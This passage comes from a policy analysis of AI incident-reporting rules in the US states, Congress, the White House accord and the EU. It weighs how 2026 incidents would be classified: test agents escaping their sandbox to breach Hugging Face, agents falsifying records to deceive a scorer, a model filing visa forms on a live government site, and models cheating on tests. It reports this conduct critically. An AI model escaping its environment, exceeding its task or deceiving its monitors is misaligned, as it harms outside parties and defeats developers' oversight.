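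The White House did not publish the framework. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* reported that companies had seen a draft and sent back changes, but that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the final version at the August meeting. People who had seen the final version told Axios that it contained no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

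Axios's unnamed sources did not make clear whether the framework provides for confidential reports to officials. They did say that it did not settle which models it covered, who in government would review them or how a company should make contact. One source summarised the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies, "you know when you're making a new" frontier model. Companies that want to cooperate with officials can do so on that basis, but a regulator could hardly penalise a company for violating it.

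Secrecy has some justification, because a framework for testing hacking ability might reveal what the government can and cannot detect. But secrecy also gives an advantage to the companies invited to the meeting. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) relays critics' warning that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Secrecy would also be a problem for incident reporting, because a smaller developer that had never seen the document could not use it to work out whether or where to report.

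### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI models being tested, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign it. Trump also signed an order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The change of name placed no new duty on developers.

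The two-page accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
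2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it identifies.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work, receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The provision on hacking clearly responds to the summer's incidents. If OpenAI had followed the accord in July, its monitors should have noticed agents reaching the internet. If they missed this, the internal team or the auditor should eventually have found that the monitors were inadequate. The board committee would have learned of the failure and required a fix. None of these steps, as Mascellino describes them, would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face, a government or the public.

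The accord therefore provides for more oversight within companies than the 2023 commitments did, but less sharing of information outside them. The 2023 commitments called for companies to work toward sharing information with governments and required public reports on new models. The accord's outside auditor might discover an incident that management had kept from the board, but would report it to the board.

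The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. The accord commits them to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could in principle include one for reporting incidents.

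The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might treat a broken promise under the accord as deceptive, as it might with the 2023 commitments. This threat is more credible for some of the accord's terms, such as hiring an auditor, because an investigator can easily check whether a company has done so. The FTC could do little about a company that stayed silent about an incident, because the accord contains no promise to disclose incidents.

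### The statement that notification "is not optional"

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) relayed a press report that the force was originally meant partly to restrain regulation and would have 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

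Five days later, the force issued a statement worded like an order. Anthropic had just told it about the visa applications and other unauthorised use of government websites. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the statement in full. In it, the force's leaders wrote that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They called this process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". They also told companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification.

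In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called the statement a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. Curi and colleagues reported that administration officials considered it a mandate. A mandate needs a legal basis, and there are three places to look for one.

The first is a statute, but the statement cites none, and the gap in federal law that Merken and Scarcella had described in September remained. They noted that after an incident, the Justice Department could use fraud and computer crime laws to argue that a company had recklessly or knowingly allowed an AI system's misconduct. But such laws punish crimes and do not create a general duty to report incidents.

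The second possibility is a contract. The statement mentions a "memorandum of understanding" that Trump had secured with leading AI companies, probably meaning the accord, which contains no promise to notify the government. A stronger private promise, if the administration had obtained one, would presumably bind only the companies that made it, while the force addressed its demand to all AI companies. A department that buys AI services could write a reporting duty into its purchase contracts, and a supplier that broke it could lose the business. The statement mentions no such clause.

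Finally, companies might face a penalty. The statement says a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", but Curi and colleagues noted that it did not explain what would happen to a company that failed to disclose an incident. Of the four offices whose heads lead the force, only the FTC routinely takes companies to court over how they treat the public.

The October demand was therefore a request backed by political pressure. That pressure may be considerable, because AI companies want federal contracts, permission to export and favorable regulation, and few would want a public quarrel with the director of national intelligence. A company might well report an incident for these reasons alone. But the pressure works best on the large companies that officials already know, and it can weaken whenever the administration's priorities change.

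The demand would also be hard to obey literally. It did not define "incident" or set a severity threshold, so OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to disclose all the thousands of incidents that Axios had reported in September. The force expected transparency toward "the entities involved and the public", but the statement did not say which office should receive developers' reports, and its only deadline was "immediately". A company could disagree with officials in good faith about whether it had complied.

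### The reporting system and the December deadlines

The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael's job is to build a reporting system for AI companies. It should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

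This list is broader than the state reporting laws in some ways. Developers deal with jailbreaks constantly, and most cause no serious harm, so the system will need a way to separate important reports from routine ones. Putting a Pentagon official in charge would help protect secret information and allow action on foreign threats. It is less clear that the defence department would pass a warning to a company like Hugging Face or to the Philadelphia police.

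It was still unclear in mid-October whether the reporting system would be compulsory. The first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to a White House account. The force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, part of which will cover "model control and accountability". The federal guidance on incidents in AI training, published on 16 October, is voluntary.

On 3 December the White House said the accord's six signatories had agreed to several deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

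The last commitment is worded more softly. The companies "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the accord, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors' work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and meet its commitment even if the audit took years.

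The dates still improve on the 2023 commitments, most of which gave outsiders no way to tell when a company was late. In January 2027 anyone will be able to ask each signatory whether it has hired an auditor and who that auditor is. But there is no deadline for reporting an incident or for completing Michael's system.

Companies sometimes bring worrying information to the government without a legal duty to do so. At the December meeting, officials and companies discussed weaknesses that AI companies had discovered in cryptography, and the White House repeated its assessment that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". This is encouraging evidence that companies will share discoveries, but weaker evidence that they will report their own incidents, which are much more embarrassing to them than flaws in someone else's cryptography.

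### Bills in Congress

A statute would resolve most of these legal questions. Members of Congress have made at least four relevant proposals, all of which would put the Commerce Department in charge.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Main legal effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Rep. Nathaniel Moran, Republican | Developers must report incidents, breaches and dangerous capabilities | Introduced on 25 June; not law |
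| FRONTIER Act | Reps. Jay Obernolte, Republican, and Lori Trahan, Democrat; Trahan revised it | Developers must report incidents; the government can block dangerous models | Introduced on 23 July and later revised; not law |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Developers need approval before releasing advanced models | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators work inside companies; developers are liable for some unintended actions by models | Draft; not law |

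Moran's bill is the narrowest. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covered and would set the reporting thresholds after consulting AI developers and other experts. The department would pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders and committee chairs. Moran said the bill would give the government "the information needed to act quickly". Because the bill leaves these decisions to the department, a company could not tell from the text alone whether a particular model or event was covered.

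This kind of delegation can take years. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, gives the example of a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. In June 2026, four years after Congress passed the law, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled. Legislators who want AI reports soon would have to write more of the definition into the bill and risk getting it wrong as the technology changes.

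The FRONTIER Act, which specifies more, grew out of a longer discussion draft from early June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The July version would have required every developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. Developers would have had to report some events even if they caused no harm, such as losing control of a model. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have received the reports.

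The July bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. No state reporting law includes such a power. Internal use would include tests like the ones that led to the summer's break-ins. Disobeying an order could bring large fines and, if wilful, criminal charges.

However, the link between reports and this power was weak. The under secretary would have had no duty to pass an incident report to the secretary, who would have had no duty to act on it. Only the outside firms that verified the roughly five largest developers would have had to refer imminent dangers. The bill also provided no money for the new office, so a report from a smaller developer might have gone unread for some time.

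Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would mainly give officials information and emergency powers.

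Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further by requiring approval before an advanced model's release. Approval would make it harder to sell a dangerous model, but it would do less about incidents like those of 2026, most of which arose in testing. A model could escape in a serious incident months before its developer applied for approval, so a separate duty would be needed to make the developer report the escape when it happened.

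The SAFE AI draft is better suited to that problem because it would put government evaluators inside the companies. An evaluator at OpenAI in June might have seen the alert about agents scanning the company's network, but might not have understood it better than OpenAI's own staff. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

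Senators were considering another approach in September, according to Merken and Scarcella. Companies would have a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and the commerce secretary could demand evidence that they had taken them. A careful company could decide to keep incident records as a result, but the duty alone would not require it to send them to anyone.

Any of these proposals that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but the process would start over. A bill would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

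### What companies and the administration want

In June 2026, before the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI published a plan for a federal law, in which it called for "more than voluntary commitments". The law would adopt the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws nationwide, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", and then displace the state laws. It would also require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release.

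Khan examined the blueprint provision by provision and found large gaps. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The agency would therefore need enough staff to keep up with every new frontier model. The plan does not define "severe risk", although several of its duties depend on that term. It also assumes that CAISI will develop methods for measuring loss of control, partly with the companies it would be measuring. Still, Khan credited the blueprint as one of the first comprehensive plans from a frontier developer, and considered its transparency requirements ready to adopt because companies and states already have templates.

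Anthropic published its own framework eight days after OpenAI's. The framework proposed testing based on aviation regulation, with the government able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic later circulated a more cautious, confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Under that bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the evaluators who tested models would not need a licence.

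Safety advocates called the leaked bill weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Their criticism seems fair on the power to block models, because a regulator that must first win in court is likely to act later than one that can act on its own finding. But the court requirement would protect a company from a mistaken or politically motivated order. The leaked bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that part of the wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

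Both companies have supported some kind of binding federal law, which is a considerable change from 2023. They would also benefit from one, because a single national rule is cheaper to follow than several state rules, and companies with large legal and safety teams can comply more easily than new competitors. These interests are a reason to check what each proposal would remove as carefully as what it would add, though they don't make the proposals wrong.

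The administration has usually preferred cooperation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the accord was announced, the vice president praised the administration's approach of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Cooperation can be quick. The accord took effect on signature, whereas a statute might take a year to pass and longer to implement. The October statement suggests that officials had also begun to see the limits of cooperation, since they were describing disclosure as an obligation within ten days of the signing.

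### Preemption of state law

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, is the most contested part of a federal reporting law because three states have already enacted their own reporting duties. The effect of a federal statute would depend on whether it added to these duties or replaced them.

OpenAI argues that federal rules should replace state ones because the most important risks from frontier models are national and often international. An agent trained in California can attack a company in New York through servers in Germany, and three states would gain little if each received a slightly different report about it. The federal government also has classified intelligence and experts in weapons and cybersecurity that no state can match.

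Khan objects mainly to the timing. Congress could displace the state laws at once, but CAISI would need years to develop the methods and standards in OpenAI's plan. Until then, no working duties would replace the state ones. Khan also warns that the blueprint would displace state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" without defining the phrase, which could lead to years of lawsuits over which laws survived.

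The July version of the FRONTIER Act carried a related risk. It would have displaced state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including those in the California, New York and Illinois laws, but it did not make this depend on the federal duties surviving in court. If judges had struck down the federal reporting duty and left the preemption clause in place, developers might have had no reporting duty under federal or state law.

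Earlier attempts at preemption failed in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump tried to limit state laws through an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order also directed the chair of the Federal Communications Commission to start a process to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

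An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order depended on courts and agencies to act against state laws. Governor Hochul still signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois enacted its law the following July. The Super Intelligence Force's statement of October 2026 didn't affect the state laws either, and in it the Force told companies to cooperate with both state and federal law enforcement.

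Congress had changed direction by December 2026. According to Transformer, none of the three major proposals would override stronger state laws. They would set a national minimum, so a developer in a state with no AI law would have a federal duty, and California could keep or strengthen its own law. The disadvantage is that companies might still have to follow several sets of rules.

This burden may be smaller than it appears for incident reports, because all three state laws let officials accept an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of their own. Congress could therefore spare companies most duplicate reports by creating such a rule, without overriding any state law. The states would decide whether the federal rule was good enough.

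## Which events have to be reported

California and the EU both had reporting laws in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. California's did not require OpenAI to report the attack, but the EU's arguably did. The two define a reportable event differently, and the bills before Congress would define it in still other ways. Wei and Heim noted that as of July 2025 there was no consensus on what counts as an AI incident, so legislators had no standard definition to copy.

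### Critical safety incidents in the state laws

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", a term that all three laws define identically, according to Arnold and Llerena. The California Legislature's text lists four categories:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
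2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Categories 1 to 3 require actual harm, though in different amounts. A single injury is enough if it results from tampering with a model's weights or from a loss of control. A catastrophic risk, by contrast, is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

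- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data could count towards the billion dollars.

Under these laws, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it led to an injury. That injury might happen years later, and the developer might never learn that the stolen model caused it.

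Category 4 can apply before a model has harmed anyone, but only if three conditions are all met. The model must have used deception to get round its developer's controls. It must have done so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, because developers expect some models to fail such tests. Its behaviour must also demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk.

### The Hugging Face breach under the state test

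The breach clearly falls outside the three categories that require harm. The agents took private code and credentials, not the weights of a frontier model. They left their test environment, which many people would call a loss of control, but nobody died or was injured. Autonomous cyberattacks are listed under catastrophic risk, but the damage was far less than a billion dollars.

That leaves deception. Arnold and Llerena went through its three elements in July and found some doubt about each.

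| Element | Reasons to think the breach met it | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Deception against the developer to subvert its controls | The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information | They may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and it was not yet public whether they had tried to hide this |
| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | The test measured hacking in a controlled environment, not attacks on real companies | The attack happened during a test of hacking |
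| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Autonomous hacking ability makes an agent's actions potentially more harmful | So do most improvements in AI, and this incident caused no injuries and limited financial loss |

Later evidence strengthens the argument on deception. METR found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions. These agents expected OpenAI's scorer to check how they had found their answers, so they were probably trying to deceive part of the developer's monitoring.

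Arnold and Llerena considered the risk element the hardest to satisfy, and METR's findings are less help in deciding whether it is met. The law doesn't specify a baseline, so a company could compare the risk with what it believed the day before the incident or with the risk from its previous model, and reach different answers.

Requiring all three elements makes the test much harder to meet than requiring any one of them. Suppose a company's lawyers give each element a 60% chance of being met and treat the three as independent. The chance that all three are met is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the lawyers could reasonably advise that the company does not have to report.

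Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials concluded the breach did not meet the reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, blamed Governor Newsom's decision to veto his broader bill, SB 1047, and sign a narrower one.

An earlier version of New York's bill shows how a broader test might work. The State Senate's text covered a frontier model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user", the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of technical controls, and unauthorised use. The Hugging Face breach fits at least two of those descriptions, and neither requires proof of deception. But the event also had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so OpenAI could still have argued that it had nothing to report.

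In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). But agencies can't rewrite a definition in a statute, so the legislature would have to make any change to the four categories.

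### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". Article 3(49), which Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting Deployer Guide* summarises, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
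- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This threshold is much lower than the one for catastrophic risk. A single death counts, as do violations of rights that injure nobody, and an indirect link to the AI system is enough. But the list covers only consequences and has no equivalent of the states' deception category, so a model that hid its actions from its developer without causing any of these harms would not have caused a serious incident.

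The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, whether by an outsider or by the model itself. Companies that sign the Code also agree to report when they have reasonable grounds to suspect that their model caused the harm. The European Commission has separately stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance isn't binding.

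Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach depends heavily on these additions. Under the Act's wording, the argument for reporting is weak. Nobody died or fell ill. A platform for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure, and nothing suggests an irreversible disruption. An exposure of personal data might have infringed the right to data protection, but Fischer and Presta write that most of the known attacks by AI agents exposed none. That leaves serious harm to property, and a few private code repositories and credentials may not be enough for that. But under the Code, a successful cyberattack on another company is clearly a reportable event.

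Bastians and Herbosch argue that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. At least two facts about this case would not hold in some similar cases. First, OpenAI had signed the Code and so had accepted its longer list, whereas Meta, which declined to sign, could argue that only the Act's definition binds it. Second, only one of the two models behind OpenAI's agents was unreleased.

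The EU AI Act's duties depend on a company placing a model on the market. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. If a future attack involved only an unreleased model, its developer could argue that the reporting duty had not yet begun. The analysis describes the point as open to interpretation, but a company with a strong reason to stay quiet might not choose the stricter reading.

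OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an event must be to require a report. Reporting in cases of doubt is at least easier now that the Commission has made clear, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

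### Control incidents and near misses in the federal guidance

The voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 starts from what an agent did. A control incident has three elements:

1. one or more AI agents take significant actions;
2. neither the operator nor an attacker instructed them to do so;
3. the actions compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to limit the task or keep it under human oversight.

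A control incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use. It need not involve hacking or affect anyone outside the company. The agencies' other examples include an agent that moves physical machinery without permission, contacts outsiders or makes an unauthorised payment.

The second element excludes actions that an attacker directed. An attacker might hide a command in a web page that an agent reads and obeys, a technique called prompt injection, or might build a hidden trigger into the model. The guidance treats the resulting actions as instructed. The agencies are distinguishing control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target and for which NIST already has a definition and procedures. The distinction also helps a company decide what to fix, since it needs better defences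 against outsiders if its agent obeyed an attacker, but may need to change the model or confine it differently if the agent acted unprompted.

In a binding law, this exclusion could delay reports. A company may not know at first whether an attacker was behind its agent's behaviour, and it could wait to report until it had ruled that out. Legislators could avoid the delay by requiring a report in either case and letting investigators classify the event later.

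The Hugging Face breach meets all three elements. OpenAI had told the agents to attack targets in a test, but nobody had told them to attack another company, and they broke through the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The breach was also a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face.

The definition also fits some of the earlier warnings, such as the agents' unauthorised messages and internet access in May. If the law had required reports of control incidents and those actions counted as significant, OpenAI would have had something to report by the end of May, more than a month before the breach.

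The guidance defines a near miss as an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming a control incident. The agencies recommend that companies track near misses because these may expose weak controls. The agencies let each company set its own criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses, so two companies could disagree about whether the same behaviour was significant. Severity scoring is among the areas the agencies list for future work.

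### The triggers proposed in Congress

Rep. Moran's bill, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), has the broadest trigger of the laws and bills compared here. A developer would have to report any of the following:

- **Evasion:** a model tries to avoid human oversight, deceive its operators or evaluators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access.
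- **Weights:** someone steals a model's weights or makes a credible attempt to, or the model appears to be trying to copy them out itself.
- **Hacking ability:** a model could materially help attacks on important software or infrastructure.
- **AI research ability:** a model shows, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up or automate AI research, with serious implications for security or public safety.
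- **Weapons ability:** a model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that they could not otherwise make.
- **Near misses:** one of the above was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but only luck or an outsider prevented it.
- **Additions:** the commerce secretary adds another kind of event by regulation.

Three of these triggers concern what a model can do, so an ordinary test result could require a report even if nothing had gone wrong. The Hugging Face breach would be reportable as evasion if the secretary had designated the models involved as covered. The bill exempts behaviour that arises solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI had not designed its test to elicit an attack on a real company.

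The near-miss clause in Moran's bill is narrower than the federal guidance. If a model reached a live government form and the developer's own filter blocked the submission, the event would count as a near miss under the guidance but not under the bill, because a safeguard worked. If the submission failed only because the website was down, the bill's clause could apply, as long as a serious risk to security or public safety had been likely. This limits near-miss reports to cases in which the developer was lucky, which are probably the most alarming ones. But it leaves out events in which several safeguards failed and the last one held, and engineers could learn a lot from those.

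The FRONTIER Act stays closer to the state laws. The July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), has almost the same four categories of critical safety incident as California's law, but the sponsors removed the injury requirement from unauthorised access to weights and from loss of control. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that large developers would also have had to report catastrophic risk arising from their models, including from internal use. The breach would probably have been reportable as a loss of control, but that term is open to interpretation, and OpenAI could have replied that it was always able to shut the agents down.

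### The visa applications

An Anthropic model filed 20 applications on a live State Department website. The filings fall outside the state laws because they injured nobody, damaged no property and did not involve deceiving the developer. They don't fit the EU's list either, because the department processed none of the applications.

The filings fit the federal guidance better. Anthropic had asked for a practice form, so the model exceeded the implicit limits of its task, and the agencies specifically mention unauthorised interactions with outside parties. The only real doubt is whether 20 incomplete forms are "significant". Under Moran's bill, the filings might not count as evasion, because anyone can open a public website and the model had no safeguard to get round.

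| Definition | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident (state laws) | No, according to California officials | No |
| Serious incident (wording of the EU AI Act) | Doubtful | No |
| Serious incident (EU Code of Practice) | Yes | Probably not |
| Control incident (voluntary federal guidance) | Yes | Probably |
| Reportable activity (Moran's bill) | Yes, if the models were covered | Doubtful |
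| Critical safety incident (July version of the FRONTIER Act) | Probably | Probably not |

### Harm, conduct or evidence of risk

Legislators can require reports based on the harm an event caused, what the model did, or what the event reveals about future risk. Most of the definitions above combine at least two of these.

Harm is usually the easiest to prove, because victims can confirm it without access to the developer's records. A harm test also keeps the number of reports low. But the reports arrive late, and Arnold and Llerena object that when a law covers only mass casualties or enormous damage, officials will mostly receive reports of events they already know about. Under a harm test, whether behaviour must be reported also depends partly on luck. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had used the same methods on a hospital and a patient had died, the same behaviour would have been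 reportable in California.

Conduct tests can apply earlier because a developer can check its own logs for unauthorised actions without knowing what happened to the victim, who may not have noticed the intrusion. But what counts as unauthorised depends on the rules the operator has set. OpenAI's agents broke a control by going online in July, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, so going online broke no rule there. A developer could have fewer control incidents by setting fewer limits. The federal definition guards against this by including implicit limits, such as the one against attacking strangers, which no operator could plausibly claim to have permitted.

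Arnold and Llerena would rather base reporting on whether an event is likely to change how the government or the public understands risk. They suggest covering information that is unexpected, points to advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or shows a failure of safety or security. This approach is the most closely tied to learning, and it would probably have covered both the breach and the visa applications.

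Categories that depend on what an event reveals are hard to apply early, because someone has to study the event first. Arnold and Llerena criticize the states' deception category for this reason, since it expects a company to judge whether catastrophic risk has increased before it sends the report that would help officials judge the same thing. Their own test is easier to apply early, because a company can tell that something surprised it before it has found the cause. But surprise is subjective, and a company that had long expected its agents to escape could say that an escape taught it nothing new. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the categories by regulation, which would help and would also allow it to stop collecting reports on problems that experts already understand.

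They also recommend that deception and loss of control be sufficient but not necessary for a report. The state laws could adopt much of this with a small amendment. Removing the words "causing death or bodily injury" from the loss-of-control category, as the FRONTIER Act's sponsors did, would probably have made the Hugging Face breach reportable in California.

### Near misses and internal use

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The weeks before the Hugging Face breach are good evidence for including near misses. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert about the agents in June but let the test continue. An official who received a report of the alert might have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone were using a shared message board. The question might not have prevented the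 breach, because OpenAI's staff knew more than any official would have.

The argument for covering internal use is that a law limited to released models would miss some of the most informative failures. The state laws don't have this limit. California's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident was associated with internal use, which implies that such incidents count. But the state laws' high threshold for harm excludes most internal incidents. The status of unreleased models under EU law is uncertain.

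Developers test models by provoking them to lie, hack and resist shutdown, and would reasonably be less willing to do so if they had to report each success. The state laws and Moran's bill both make exceptions for such tests. Moran's exception is narrower, because it applies only if the behaviour came solely from the test, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do once deployed. A sensible boundary would be the edge of the test environment. A model that hacks a simulated company inside a sealed environment has done what the test was designed to provoke, but the developer should report an escape from that environment whatever the purpose of the test.

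### Too many reports, or too little searching

A broad trigger could produce more reports than any agency could read. Anthropic's second search of its records flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, but none revealed another case as serious as the known break-ins. Small misdeeds are also common. Arnold and Llerena cite a METR report from earlier in 2026 that found models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Under Moran's bill, cheating on an ordinary test might count as an attempt to deceive evaluators, so a developer could owe the Commerce Department a detailed description of each attempt. A small office like New York's would struggle to handle even a fraction of those reports.

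Broad triggers could also discourage companies from looking for problems. If every discovery had to be reported, some companies might not search at all, for fear of bad publicity and lawsuits. Arnold and Llerena describe the same danger for risk assessments. A company that must report only what its assessments reveal, with no minimum standard for them, has a reason to do fewer of them or to do them badly.

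Supporters of broader reporting have answers to both objections. One is to match the effort a report requires to the severity of the event. Arnold and Llerena argue that when reports are short and easy to prepare, as in the state laws, they can cover a wide range of events, and that legislators should reserve narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. If an agent broke into another company's systems, for example, the developer might have to give immediate notice and a full account later, while a blocked attempt to go online would need only a line in a log. Developers would classify events themselves, at least at first, so officials would need to check a sample of those classified as minor. Officials would also need a common severity scale, which the federal guidance leaves for later.

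Periodic summaries would reduce the volume further. Each quarter, a developer could report how often its agents had tried to leave a test environment, how many attempts had succeeded and which controls had failed. Arnold and Llerena would let companies anonymise and combine such reports, so that those that looked hard for problems would not suffer for finding them. They add that regular reporting removes a reason to rush assessments just before a release. Summaries suit minor events better than early signs of a serious one, because they delay the information. A quarterly summary covering May and June, for example, might have reached officials only after the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems.

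California already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. But developers write the frameworks that govern these assessments, so a developer could plan few assessments and have little to summarise.

Minimum testing duties would deal with this problem more directly. A law could require developers to check that test environments are sealed before each major test, monitor agents for unauthorised network activity, and search their records at fixed intervals. Companies would then gain less by not searching, because that would itself break the law. The work seems manageable for large developers, since Anthropic identified three break-ins within a day of starting its first review. The law would also need to set a standard for how thorough a search must be, because that review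 missed a fourth break-in.

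## Deadlines, recipients and the contents of a report

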